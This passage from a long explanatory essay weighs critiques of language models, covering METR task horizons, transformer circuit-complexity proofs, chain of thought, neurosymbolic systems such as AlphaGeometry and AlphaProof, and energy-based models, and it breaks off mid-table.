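METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in the time a skilled person needs, before a model fails half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a limit of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The limit was at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026.

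METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks come largely from software work, where a model can often run its code to see whether it works. A 50% success rate is also far too low for many jobs.

The trend doesn't refute LeCun's formula either. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to give the number of steps at which success falls to one half:

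H = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e)

This is 69 steps for e = 0.01 and 693 for e = 0.001, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can manage tasks ten times as long. METR's horizons could have grown because models make fewer errors or repair more of them. Either way, the growth is evidence against LeCun's practical conclusion that autoregressive models are "doomed", since they can now do tasks that take a person hours.

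### Orbits without gravity

A model may carry out long tasks without modeling the world behind them. The clearest evidence for LeCun on this point comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, with no text. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

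In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could already predict orbits by treating them as ellipses. Isaac Newton went further and explained them by a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the network had got as far as Newton, the researchers trained it further to predict this force and searched for the formula that best described its answers. They got nonsense, and a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One of them was

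F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't even depend on distance. A simple program that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave answers that led back to Newton's law every time. The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a few force values from an orbit and asked for the rest. The results were mostly poor, but this was a small test, and the prompt didn't mention that the values were forces.

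Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, the game in which Kenneth Li's team had read the state of the board from a network's activity. When they trained networks to output the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to have recovered just enough of the board to predict moves. Even so, learning to predict moves helped with new questions. A transformer with this training correctly judged which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

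Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the way Vafa's team had set up the task. The team divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from examples which bins were close together in space, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues used plain coordinates instead. At first, small errors grew until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off, but adding noise to the training data taught the network to correct for them.

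The improved network still computed ellipses, as Kepler had. To get forces, Liu and colleagues had to let it see only the last two positions. The reason is that, for a short time step Δt,

position(t + Δt) ≈ 2 × position(t) − position(t − Δt) + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the pull. The researchers could read the force from the network's activity with an R² of about 0.999.

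This result gives LeCun's critique mixed support. A standard transformer trained to predict the next position can represent Newton's force, so autoregressive prediction doesn't prevent a network from doing so. But the researchers knew the law beforehand and chose the two-position window to suit it. They also kept the sun's mass fixed, which made the problem easier than the original. The network that computed ellipses made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured the shallower model.

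### Impossible videos and household robots

Psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them something impossible, such as an object that vanishes while hidden behind a screen, and watching for surprise. *IntPhys 2*, by Florian Bordes and colleagues at Meta (2025), applies this idea to machines. Its simulated videos come in possible and impossible versions, and test whether a model detects violations of the principles that objects persist, keep their properties, move continuously and don't pass through each other. Most of the models scored around 50%, the score expected from guessing, while people were right almost every time. The models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so we can't infer from these scores how the multimodal models of 2026 would do.

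In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, LeCun says that language models can pass the bar exam, but no machine can learn to clear a table and fill the dishwasher on the first try, as a ten-year-old can. He also asks where his "Level 5" car is, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen.

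The best counter-evidence is from robots that use the technology he criticises. Google DeepMind made RT-2 (2023) by training a model of web text and images further on robot demonstrations, with arm movements written as tokens. The robot could then follow some instructions that the demonstrations had not covered. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 (2025) also starts from a model trained on web data. It first predicts in words what to do next, such as picking up a plate, and then predicts the movements. Robots running it have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

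Both systems also needed robot data, which fits LeCun's claim that text alone is not enough. But what they learned from the web did carry over to physical tasks. Neither system comes close to the ten-year-old's one-shot learning, and a successful demonstration doesn't show how often a robot fails.

### Discrete tokens and digital computers

LeCun's complaint about unwritten common sense concerns learning from text, and may not apply to a model that also learns from cameras or robots. The error formula describes autoregressive generation, though it applies equally to any other process that never checks for errors. His objection to predicting every pixel concerns the training objective, so it would still hold for a network that produced a whole frame at once. His complaint about planning concerns the architecture.

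One of his objections is that tokens suit text, which is already discrete, but not a continuous signal such as video. Liu and colleagues' work on orbits supports him, since plain coordinates worked better than binned ones. But this is an objection to tokens rather than to digital computation, because the plain coordinates were also stored as bits on an ordinary digital computer. A program on such a computer can treat 3.1 and 3.2 either as close together or as unrelated symbols.

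LeCun's own design is made of neural networks that can run on digital computers. By June 2026 he was less absolute about language models. Observer reported him saying at the VivaTech conference that building better ones could be a path to human-level AI, but "it's kind of a slow way".

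## Which limits belong to one architecture, and which to all digital computation?

When a network fails an experiment, the cause may be its training data, its objective or its architecture, and finding out which often takes more experiments. A mathematical proof about an architecture can show that the architecture is the cause, because the proof covers every possible setting of the weights, whatever the training data or objective. Computer scientists have proved several such results about the transformer.

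### A fixed number of steps

A transformer passes a text through a stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text has a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the attention step computes a new vector for position i from the old ones:

yᵢ = αᵢ₁v₁ + αᵢ₂v₂ + … + αᵢₙvₙ

Here n is the number of positions, the v's come from the old vectors, and the α's are weights that add up to 1 and set how much position i takes from each position. The new vectors in a step don't depend on one another, so a computer can calculate them all at once. But each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so a model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work in sequence. A longer text makes each round bigger but doesn't add any rounds.

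In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) worked out how this restriction limits transformers by comparing them with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each output 0 or 1, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same for inputs of every length and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or majority gates, which output 1 if most of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer that answers without writing any intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰.

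Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual way to prove such results, which is to build a small circuit for each part of a layer and join the circuits together. The number of layers is fixed, so the depth of the combined circuit is fixed too. The majority gates are needed because attention averages over all n positions, which the simpler gates can't do at a fixed depth.

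The proof assumes that the model stores each number with about log n bits, just enough to number the n positions in the text. For the 2,048 positions that GPT-3 could read, that is 11 bits. David Chiang showed in *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) that the limit still holds at a precision far beyond what is practical. The limit applies only when inputs are long enough, so a transformer may solve short cases of a problem outside TC⁰. It also concerns only perfect solutions, so a model could still be right most of the time.

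### Five cups

In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups two at a time. Suppose there are five cups and the ball starts in place 5. If the swaps are 1 with 3, then 3 with 5, then 2 with 4, the ball ends in place 3. If the first two swaps happen in the opposite order, it ends in place 1.

With two cups, the order of the swaps doesn't matter. The ball is back where it started if the number of swaps is even, and a circuit of fixed depth can count them all at once. There are shortcuts for three and four cups as well. But Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use a 1989 theorem by David Barrington to show that following every possible series of swaps among five objects is a complete problem for a class called NC¹, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in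 the class.

Circuits for NC¹ are allowed to get slowly deeper as the input gets longer. To follow 1,024 swaps, a circuit can combine them in pairs into 512 rearrangements, combine those into 256, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. A million swaps take twenty. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so this method must fail at some length. If another method let it succeed at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Most specialists believe the classes are different, but nobody has proved this, or even that any problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰.

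The limit could also be very high. If a network with 100 layers completed one round of combining per layer, it could follow 2¹⁰⁰ swaps, more than any text will ever contain. So the theorem doesn't by itself explain why a large model fails on a few dozen swaps.

Merrill and colleagues therefore trained networks on a closely related task, which uses 60 of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. A single-layer recurrent network learned to follow sequences of every length they tried, but the transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. A recurrent network updates a running summary after every word, so a longer text gives it more steps.

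They found the same weakness in state-space models, a newer kind of network that also carries a summary h from word to word:

hᵢ = Ahᵢ₋₁ + Bxᵢ

where xᵢ is the current input and A and B are tables of numbers. In one popular version, A is the same for every input. In another, called Mamba, the input can change A, but only in a way that makes each number in the summary larger or smaller. Neither version can follow the swaps unless TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. When the researchers let the input determine all of A, a swap could exchange two numbers in the summary, and a single layer learned the task.

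All these networks are digital programs, and some can follow the cups while others probably can't, so the limit belongs to certain architectures. Removing it may slow training. Developers like transformers because they can process a whole training text in parallel, whereas an ordinary recurrent network has to go through it word by word. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. If they are right, the companies that train the largest models have a strong economic reason to keep an architecture with this weakness, even though digital computation doesn't require it.

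### Writing down the steps

The 2022 proof doesn't cover a model that reads its own output. A model that writes a chain of thought goes through all its layers again for every token it writes, so with L layers and t written tokens before the answer, it does

L × (t + 1)

rounds in sequence. In the cup example, it could write the ball's place after each swap: 5, 3, 3. To write each number it needs only the previous number and the next swap, which is easy for a network with few layers. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues found a large effect in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). On a task of this kind with five possible answers, transformers that answered at once were mostly right about 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

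The computational power a transformer gains from chain of thought depends on how many intermediate steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, analyzed this relationship for an input of length n, and Kolaitis and Sengupta add the case with no limit on the number of steps.

| Number of written steps | What some transformer can solve |
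|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything that needs only a fixed number of internal states, such as the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

P is the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n³. It includes sorting a list, finding a route on a map and most of what computers do every day.

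The proof for P has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. At each step, the rules use the machine's current state and the symbol under the head to decide what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The transformer writes one token for every step, recording these three things. To find out what the head is now reading, it

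1. adds up all the earlier moves to get the head's position,
2. looks for the last time the head was there, and
3. reads the symbol that the machine wrote at that time.

Attention can do each of these because it gives the model access to everything it has written. But a model with this many written steps can't solve any problem outside P, because an ordinary computer can calculate each token in polynomial time.

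Merrill and Sabharwal had to assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual way of rescaling the numbers between layers. The result in the last row of the table needs less idealisation, since Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 proof of it for softmax attention, which real models use.

### What Turing universality guarantees

Turing also showed that one machine can simulate any other Turing machine. This universal machine reads a description of the other machine from its tape and carries out that machine's rules. Every ordinary computer is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite. This is why the same laptop can run a recurrent network, a transformer or a chess program.

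According to the widely accepted Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure that a person could follow mechanically. So if any such procedure would produce the competence the critics found missing, a digital computer can run it, given enough time and memory. This makes it hard to infer a limit on all digital systems from a limit on one, because the same computer can run a different program.

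But universality doesn't guarantee that a suitable procedure exists, since some well-defined functions have none, a fact that a separate argument against digital minds starts from. It also doesn't help anyone find the procedure or make it run quickly. A home computer from the 1980s with enough added memory could in principle run any program that exists today, but it might take centuries to produce a sentence. Universality also leaves open whether the program would understand anything in Bender and Koller's sense, because it concerns only which symbols a machine can produce from which others.

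Universality proves little by itself, as the history of AI shows. In the 1970s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon proposed that a physical symbol system, roughly a machine that builds and transforms structures of symbols, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". In *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis*, Rosenbloom (2023) explains that the two men thought such systems sufficient because they were universal and because they were the most successful AI programs of the time. Neural networks have since done better on many tasks, which weakens the second reason. Rosenbloom thinks universality alone supports only the weaker claim that symbol systems are sufficient in principle. If a mind has to do statistical calculations as fast as it handles symbols, a system that builds those calculations from slower symbolic steps may get the right answer too late.

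### Expressible, learnable and affordable

A task can therefore be impossible for a system in three ways, and a proof or an experiment may address only one.

- A task is expressible if some setting of the weights would make the network do it correctly.
- It is learnable if training finds such a setting from the data available.
- It is affordable if the system can do it with an acceptable amount of time, memory and energy.

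Marcus's network can copy every number if its weights connect each input to the matching output, but training on even numbers alone doesn't produce those weights.

Another case is parity, the question of whether a string of digits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. It has the same structure as the shell game with two cups. Transformers can express a solution, but they have great trouble learning one from answers alone. If the digits are random, knowing all but one of them still leaves the number of 1s equally likely to be even or odd, so only the complete string gives any information about the answer. Gradient descent therefore gets little guidance, because almost no small change to the weights reduces the error.

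In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?*, Liu and Lee (2026) found a failure that looks like the theoretical limit but has other causes. They showed models short videos with three identical cups or cards and five swaps. All the existing models they tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, scored close to the one in three expected from guessing. Liu and Lee also proved that tracking five or more identical objects in a video is NC¹-complete. But the models did no better than chance with two cups, where that proof doesn't apply, and their accuracy dropped sharply after a single swap. Some models wrote out a logical list of swaps that had not happened, so the mistake was in perception.

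The researchers then taught Molmo2, a model already trained to follow objects in videos, to write down an object's coordinates every half second before answering. After training on 300 text-only examples, its accuracy rose from near chance to 91%. The model already had the ability it needed but didn't use it when asked an ordinary question. A critic who had seen only the first scores might have concluded that transformers can't track objects at all. The study is from March 2026, and newer models may do better without this help.

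The results in the table show that suitable weights exist, but Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked when a transformer trained on short chains of thought will also get longer ones right. Using an idealised model of learning in which training favours simple solutions, they concluded that transformers with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking positions can be expected to generalise to longer cases only on problems in TC⁰. If so, a model that has to learn the steps from short examples may lose the extra power that comes from writing them down.

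One obstacle is the second step in imitating a Turing machine, finding the last time the head visited a cell. A model that learns to do this in short texts tends to fail in longer ones. Kraus and colleagues avoided this problem by giving every cell its own name and having the model record only changes. Suppose a cell starts at 0, and the record contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The model can work out by counting that the cell now holds 1, without knowing which change came last. They proved that, with this format and a vocabulary that grows with the problem, a transformer can learn to imitate any Turing machine in a way that carries over to longer cases. In their experiments, similar changes to the format helped real networks generalise. The obstacle therefore depends partly on how people write the training examples.

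Other tasks can be learned but take too long to carry out. The language models that failed to move large towers in the Tower of Hanoi could still write a correct program for doing so. For 64 disks, that program has to make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ moves, which would take more than 500,000 years at a million moves a second. No other kind of machine could write out the solution quickly, because the solution contains that many moves.

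Even problems in P can take too long to solve. To decide whether a driver can get from one place to another along one-way streets, Merrill and Sabharwal's method needs about n² written steps for a description of n tokens, though a shorter method may exist. For 10,000 tokens, that is 100 million steps. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would need more than eleven days, while an ordinary program could find the answer in a fraction of a second. Merrill and Sabharwal call such long chains "likely intractable in practice". A model that can write and run the ordinary program avoids most of this delay.

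### From one architecture to every digital machine

Most of the evidence in the four critiques concerns learning, though LeCun also objects to how language models produce their answers. These arguments can all be correct even if some digital program has every ability the critics were looking for.

The proof about transformers is a useful model for arguing that all digital machines share a limit. It starts from a property that every transformer has, a fixed number of layers, and shows how that property prevents a transformer that answers at once from solving certain problems. Systems whose number of sequential steps can grow with the input avoid this limit. Such an argument about all digital machines would have to start from something they all share, such as their use of discrete symbols. It would also have to explain why these machines must learn slowly, misapply rules or lose the connection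 between words and things, and why analog machines would not. None of the four papers contains an argument of this kind.

Someone who can't identify such a property can still argue by induction from the systems that have failed. This argument doesn't have to explain the failures, but it works only if those systems are a representative sample of all digital programs. The transformer results are a reason to be careful about that assumption, because a change as small as letting a network write before it answers can expand what the same architecture computes from TC⁰ to all of P.

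## Does adding symbols to neural networks supply what was missing?

Marcus proposed fixing networks that misapply rules by joining them to programs that apply rules exactly. Such neurosymbolic systems have become a popular research topic since about 2021, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), reprinted from *Nature*. The article also reports that when the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its members, the vast majority said neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence. If the combination works, it supports the view that the critics were pointing to a better digital method.

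### Ways of combining them

In one arrangement, a neural network proposes options and a symbolic program explores or checks them. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, far too many to search exhaustively, so DeepMind's AlphaGo used networks to pick promising moves and a conventional search program to explore them.

Another way to add symbols is to have a language model write a program that a computer then runs. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, prompted GPT-2 with a story in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 gave the number of frogs now on the log as seventeen. A system such as the Program-Aided Language model would write 6 − 2 + 3 in Python and have the computer calculate the answer. This prevents arithmetic errors, though the model can still write the wrong expression.

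Engineers can also build rules into a network's training. Logic tensor networks give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose a network looks at a photograph and gives "this is a cat" the value a = 0.9 but "this is an animal" only b = 0.3. One common formula for the truth of "if it is a cat, it is an animal" is

min(1, 1 − a + b) = 0.4

Training then adjusts the weights to bring this value closer to 1, so the network learns from the rule as well as from the photographs. The rule influences the network's answers, but they can still break it.

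Finally, a neural network can process an image while a symbolic program reasons about its contents. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher at MIT, built such a system to answer questions such as whether the rubber object in a scene is behind the green one. She told *Nature* that a network alone needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, while her system needs a tenth as many to match it and reaches 92% with a hundredth. Lake and colleagues would expect her system to need fewer examples, since the program already contains the concept of one object being behind another.

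### Marcus's four steps

In a 2020 essay, Marcus set out four steps towards what he called robust AI, meaning AI that could apply its knowledge as systematically and reliably as an ordinary adult.

- Hybrid architecture: a system should combine learning from data with operations over variables, which hold for every value.
- Large-scale knowledge, some of it abstract and causal: people know that if you break a bottle of liquid, some of it will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour. GPT-2 wrote that the water from a broken bottle "will probably roll".
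- Reasoning: the system should draw conclusions from this knowledge in situations it has not met before.
- Cognitive models: the system should keep an internal record of a situation and update it, as a video game keeps track of a character's position and health. When GPT-2 read that someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not picked them up, it placed them at the home of the person's mother.

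Marcus called the need for such internal models his most central claim, and wrote that systems without them would "forever resemble GPT-2". Later language models easily handle stories about frogs and laundry, although nobody gave them the explicit records he wanted. Either his prediction was wrong, or the networks learned internal models from text, as the small Othello network did to some extent. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written in 2026, Marcus says that only the first of his four steps has been achieved so far.

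### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry proves theorems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. It is a good case for finding out which half does what, because researchers have tested the halves separately. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how it works:

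1. A person translates the problem into a small formal language. In a simple example, triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the system must prove that the angles at B and C are equal.
2. A symbolic engine applies rules of the form "if P₁ and P₂ and … then Q" to everything it knows. It also writes facts about angles, lengths and ratios as linear equations and solves them. It stops when it reaches the goal or can deduce nothing new.
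3. If the engine is stuck, a language model suggests an extra point, here the midpoint D of BC.
4. The engine tries again. Now BD = DC, so triangles ABD and ACD have the same three side lengths, and their angles at B and C must match.

The engine can't do the third step itself, because its rules only relate points already in the diagram and there are infinitely many points to add. The language model learned from the engine's proofs which points to suggest. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce what it could, and traced each conclusion back to the facts its proof needed. When a proof used a point that the theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of a useful addition. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, none written by people, and about 9 million of the proofs used extra points.

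The table compares AlphaGeometry with other systems on 30 olympiad problems. An average gold medallist would solve about 26 of them.

| System | Source of extra points | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, writing proofs in English | GPT-4 | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | None | 14 |
| Same engine | GPT-4 | 15 |
| Same engine | Rules written by people | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | Its trained network | 25 |
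| HAGeo's faster engine | Random choice | 25 |
| HAGeo | Simple geometric rules | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | Several larger networks | 30 |

The two HAGeo results make the neural network look less important than the first five results suggest. In those five, the engine seems to supply the logic and the trained network the insight. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses no neural network. It adds a point if the point has some special property, such as lying where three lines cross. Even adding random points matched AlphaGeometry's score of 25, and beat it by one if we exclude an AlphaGeometry proof in which Duan and colleagues found a mistake.

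Their engine is about twenty times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can reason about one point under two names, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that fast guessing can replace much of the network's contribution. The results from AlphaGeometry's successor are consistent with this. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that on 26 problems that need extra points, the engine solved 2 with the network's single best suggestions and 9 when it could try 32 samples. The full system, which searches much more widely, solved 42 of a larger set of 50 problems, while its engine alone solved 16.

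### AlphaProof and the proof checker

The network plays a larger role in AlphaProof, which DeepMind built for other kinds of mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof works inside Lean, a program in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Lean keeps a list of what the proof has established and what remains to prove. The network reads this list, suggests next steps (called tactics), and estimates how much work is left. A search program tries the tactics in Lean and follows up the promising ones.

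Suppose the goal is to show that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. A useful tactic introduces p, the smallest factor above 1 of

n! + 1

where n! is the product of all the numbers from 1 to n. Every number from 2 to n divides n! and so leaves a remainder of 1 here, which means that p must be larger than n. Lean can check this argument, but something else has to think of n! + 1.

AlphaProof's network learned first from code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in human-written proofs. After that, it learned by trial and error as it tried to prove or disprove some 80 million formal statements, which a language model had translated from about a million problems. Mistranslations did little harm, because Lean can still check a proof of a mistranslated problem. The network lost one point for each tactic it used, so it learned to prefer short proofs.

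Lean stayed the same throughout this training, while AlphaProof solved more and more problems it had not trained on. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past non-geometry IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps. So the improvement came from learning, although the network could not have learned in this way without Lean to check its proofs.

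At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, and AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem. Together they earned a silver-medal score, but they took days of computation instead of the two sessions of four and a half hours that contestants have.

### Who gets the credit for tools?

In July 2025, Marcus argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the big AI companies had adopted his approach without admitting it. OpenAI's o3 can write and run Python code, and Python is a symbolic system. He quotes François Chollet as saying that combining a language model with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. Marcus's main evidence was xAI's graph of Grok 4's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. More computing power brought diminishing gains, while adding tools brought a large one.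 At launch, xAI reported scores of about 25% without tools and 39% with them.

That result compares Grok with and without tools, but it doesn't isolate symbolic reasoning, because the tools also included web search. The Tower of Hanoi is a cleaner case, since models that failed to write out the moves for a large tower could write a short program that produces them. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus describes a 2026 study at Tufts University in which robots had to solve the puzzle with blocks. A hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural system. With four blocks, which were new to both kinds of system, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural systems never did. The hybrid also used far less energy. But Marcus concedes that it was designed for this task, while the neural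 systems were general-purpose.

Critics answer that a network that learns to use Python is a success for learning. An anonymous commenter in the discussion thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI* called Marcus's essay a "surrender", arguing that by Marcus's standard the AI companies had been winning since 2022. A stronger reply is that Python has existed for decades, but GPT-2 could not have made good use of it. The geometry results also show that a good tool isn't enough, because GPT-4's suggestions helped AlphaGeometry's engine solve only one more problem. Richard Sutton, known for arguing that general methods beat built-in human knowledge, told *Nature* that adding a hand-made symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

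Marcus had already answered part of this in 2022, while arguing with LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*. By his account, both agreed that human-like AI must manipulate symbols, but expected it to learn how. He wrote that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid", separating how a system came to manipulate symbols from whether it does so now.

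Marcus claims that a capable system will use symbols when it runs, and he suspects that engineers must build the symbolic machinery in. Tool use supports the first idea more than the second. Marcus says that OpenAI built in the capacity to call Python, whereas OpenAI said it had trained o3 by reinforcement learning to decide when to use tools. Both can be true, because engineers supplied the interpreter and the model learned how to use it.

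Leaked source code showed that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, contains a 3,167-line conventional program with 486 branch points. Marcus later concluded in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the assistant is better "because it is neurosymbolic" and not because of scaling. His evidence doesn't establish this, because he doesn't compare Claude Code with the same model without that program, or with a weaker model inside it. The ARC-AGI-3 scores allow something like both comparisons. With the harness (the program surrounding the model) fixed, newer models raised the best score from under 1% to 62.7%, and a different harness then took GPT-6 Astra to 99.9%. The harness therefore matters a great deal, but here it helped by preserving the model's own reasoning, not by reasoning for it.

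### What plain language models can now do

Three days after DeepMind announced its silver-medal score, Marcus published *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), which predicted that generative AI "will soon flame out". Early in 2025, Chervonyi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1 and a reasoning version of Gemini solved none of their 50 geometry problems. A year after Marcus's prediction, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a general language model had reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad. Both models solved five of the six problems, including one in geometry, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. OpenAI said its model had used no tools.

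This is the best evidence against the view that such mathematics needs a hybrid. DeepMind used a proof checker and a geometry engine to approach the task in 2024, but plain language models could do it in 2025. Chervonyi and colleagues had seen hints of this when they asked AlphaGeometry2's networks to write whole proofs without the engine. Most of the steps were valid, though the proofs were incomplete. They thought language models might eventually manage alone, but that tools would "stay essential" until the models were faster and stopped making things up.

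The companies haven't published everything about how they trained the 2025 models, so symbolic programs may have helped in training even if the models didn't use them in the contest. Marcus suspects that many companies train models on the output of symbolic rules. AlphaProof shows how useful a checker can be in training, and a network trained with one may need it less afterwards.

Symbolic programs also have two advantages that a better network wouldn't remove. If a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, a proof that Lean accepts is correct, whereas a proof in English needs an expert to check it. And a short program can carry out a million identical steps with far less computation than a language model needs to write them down.

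### Symbols that people supplied

A child has to learn which things are worth having a concept for, but in the best-known hybrids, people have already chosen most of the concepts. AlphaGeometry began with a language of nine basic relations, such as "these points lie on a line", which could express only 66% of the International Mathematical Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. DeepMind's researchers extended the language by hand to cover 88%, which still left out problems with inequalities or a variable number of points. Gemini automatically translated only 33 of 44 problems from English into this language.

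Adding diagrams didn't help much either. Chervonyi and colleagues trained one version of the network on pictures as well as text, and on its own it solved no more problems than the text-only version. It did make different suggestions, which helped when it was combined with other networks.

Writing down symbols for everyday life is much harder. The Cyc project started in 1984 and now has more than 25 million statements, including one that people love their children. Rules like this have exceptions, and the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling told *Nature* that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea". A language model might translate ordinary sentences into symbols, but it can make mistakes. When Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, had GPT-3 translate a sentence about touching a blue object into Cyc's language, its answer implied that the date was touching the object.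 Newer models would probably do better, but the example shows how a system that reasons exactly can be given nonsensical statements to reason from.

Mao hopes that systems will eventually "invent their own symbolic representation", as a scientist might introduce a new quantity such as mass. Networks do develop symbol-like mechanisms when they learn from text, but text already consists of symbols that people invented. No system has yet been shown to form its own general set of symbols from cameras and other sensors and then reason with them exactly across many subjects. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* itself lists symbol grounding and building new world models among the unsolved problems, and calls a neurosymbolic design "necessary but not sufficient".

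Adding a symbolic program to a neural network therefore improves understanding, in the sense of competence on new cases, wherever people can state the rules. It connects words to things, the other sense of understanding, only in special domains. Running a Python program, for example, reveals its meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, but no interpreter or proof checker can connect the word "coconut" to a coconut.

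### A digital remedy

HAGeo runs entirely on ordinary processors. AlphaProof's main training used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days, and those chips are digital too. GPT-4 proved none of the 30 geometry theorems, while HAGeo, which has no neural network, proved 28. Since another digital method supplied what GPT-4 lacked, GPT-4's failure can't have been due to digital computation.

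The dispute over credit does not affect this conclusion. Either a digital program supplied the missing ability, as Marcus says, or a digital network learned it, as his opponents say. Marcus wants AI to make more use of exact operations on discrete symbols, which are what digital computers do best, so his complaint is almost the opposite of an objection to digital machines.

These successes don't show that a digital machine can reach general understanding, because each hybrid that clearly outperformed networks did so in a domain whose symbols people had already worked out. A pessimist can count Cyc as another failure and doubt that anyone will ever find the missing steps. But a network's inability to follow a rule exactly is no longer evidence about all digital machines.

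## Do energy-based models supply what was missing?

LeCun wants neural networks to learn how well an answer fits a situation and then search for the answer that fits best, without adding a symbolic program. An energy-based model does this by giving each pair of situation and answer a number, called its energy, which is low when the two fit. Researchers have used such models to plan the movements of real robot arms, though only for short tasks. These models also differ less from ordinary language models than LeCun's criticisms imply.

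### Choosing the answer with the lowest energy

Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, write the energy as F(x, y), where x is the situation and y is a candidate answer. The model answers with

the y for which F(x, y) is smallest

Suppose x is a picture of a snowy road and y is one of three things a driver could do:

| Candidate answer y | Energy F(x, y) | exp(−F) | Probability |
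|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 1 | 0.368 | 70.5% |
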